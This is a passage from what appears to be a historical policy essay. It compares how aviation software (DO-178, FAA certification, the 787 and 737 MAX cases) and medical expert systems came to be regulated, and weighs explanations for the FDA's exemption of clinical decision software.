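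In 1982 RTCA, an advisory body with members from industry and government, published DO-178, a standard that bases the amount of checking on what a software failure could do, so developers do not have to calculate how likely a bug is. The 1992 version, DO-178B, had 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, 28 for software whose failure would be minor, and none for software that could not affect safety.

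For the most dangerous category, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft's weight is on its wheels and the wheels are turning. Three tests are enough to check that reverse thrust is available when both conditions are true and unavailable when either one alone is false. The tests cannot reveal that a third condition is missing, the same weakness that left the antibiotic program without an allergy check.

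The FAA accepts DO-178, which is not itself a law, as one way to satisfy its binding safety rules, and a manufacturer may propose another. But a manufacturer cannot sell an airliner for ordinary service without the FAA's approval, so most enforcement happens before an airliner enters service, and a count of fines would miss it. The FAA can also act on faults it learns about later. In 2015 it ordered airlines to switch off the power on Boeing 787s periodically, because a software counter would overflow after 248 days and could cut all alternating-current power. Boeing had found the fault in a laboratory. An overflowing counter also caused the Yakima overdose, but that fault was discovered only after a patient had received the radiation.

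Aviation companies had wanted federal regulation since the 1920s, when they saw that people would not buy tickets for flights they thought dangerous. Their engineers later helped write DO-178, and the FAA lets approved engineers employed by manufacturers do much of the checking. This saves the agency money but can weaken the review. The FAA left much of the safety assessment of the 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that worked as specified relied on one faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

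### What the comparisons favour

| Field | Regulator | People who could tell they were affected | Organised support |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law of 1978 | Created by the law | Citizens in government files | Public opposition to SAFARI |
| Article 15 | National authorities | Few, at first | The Commission and data protection authorities |
| American credit | Several existing agencies | Rejected applicants | Women's groups |
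| Aircraft | FAA | Passengers and crews | Manufacturers and airlines |
| Medical expert systems | FDA | Few, since patients seldom saw the program | No comparable campaign |

Medical expert systems had a regulator, so the lack of an agency cannot explain the difference. But the people affected by these programs did not know it, and no group wanted binding rules. A patient who received the wrong drug might never learn that a computer had suggested it, while an applicant could at least read a refusal letter.

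The doctor's role in the decision probably explains much of why so little became binding law, but software can be regulated even when a professional takes the blame. Investigators often blame pilots for crashes, yet the FAA still approves the software pilots use. A crash is public, it endangers the pilot as well as the passengers, and investigators examine the whole aircraft. In a hospital, the program's contribution could go unnoticed because the doctor had signed off on the decision.

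The doctor's responsibility was partly a product of regulation. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) notes that law regularly determines whether a person stays involved in an automated decision, and warns policymakers against assuming that adding a person will fix a machine's weaknesses. The FDA's exemption gave vendors a reason to leave the last step to a doctor, even if the doctor had little time to check it. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Ben Wagner calls the use of people as rubber stamps "quasi-automation".

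The collapse of the expert system market is a weaker explanation. The FDA drafted its exemption in 1987, when companies were still eagerly selling expert systems, and Congress wrote a similar one into law in 2016, when clinical decision support was common. The collapse may still explain why no test case reached a court, because it left fewer programs to sue over. Some cases probably also settled.

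The dates also make it hard to explain the original exemption by industry opposition. Medical software companies organised against the FDA's plans in 1996, nine years after the agency had proposed the exemption. Even then, according to Washington Technology, they had no common response, partly because they knew so little about what the FDA was considering. One trade association's vice president accepted that some software which had "fallen through the cracks" might need regulation. She expected several years of rulemaking and legal appeals, while an FDA official hoped to draft new rules in about a year. Opposition may have helped to stop the replacement for the old test, but organised companies could also lose, as the 1995 directive shows.

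Money and expert disagreement seem to have affected what kind of rule was adopted more than whether one was adopted. The credit law made lenders do the explaining, and aircraft manufacturers had to produce the evidence for their own approval. Both fields adopted rules without a perfect method. Disagreement was a greater obstacle where a proposal needed specialists to define good work, as in the dispute over licences for software engineers. Because the ACM opposed it, that proposal lost the support of the profession it was meant to regulate.

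Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, offers a cultural explanation, contrasting a European tradition of protecting human dignity by involving a person with an American tradition of valuing automation as fair and objective. The credit law fits her account well, since it lets the computer decide as long as the lender gives reasons. But the FDA exempted programs precisely because a person was involved, which looks more like the European idea. Dignity alone also cannot explain why Europe's rule had so little effect until after 2018. Fines, regulators with stronger powers and the growth of automated scoring fit that timing better.

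The case for restraint was strongest in 1987, when few hospitals used these programs and nobody had shown that they injured patients. It weakened as their use spread, because a low count of injuries could mean either that doctors caught most errors or that nobody traced them. Hospital records of both the program's advice and the patient's outcome could help distinguish these possibilities. The FDA's internal files might show why Harvey Rudolph's replacement for the exemption never appeared, whether because of money, industry pressure or a belief that doctors were enough protection.
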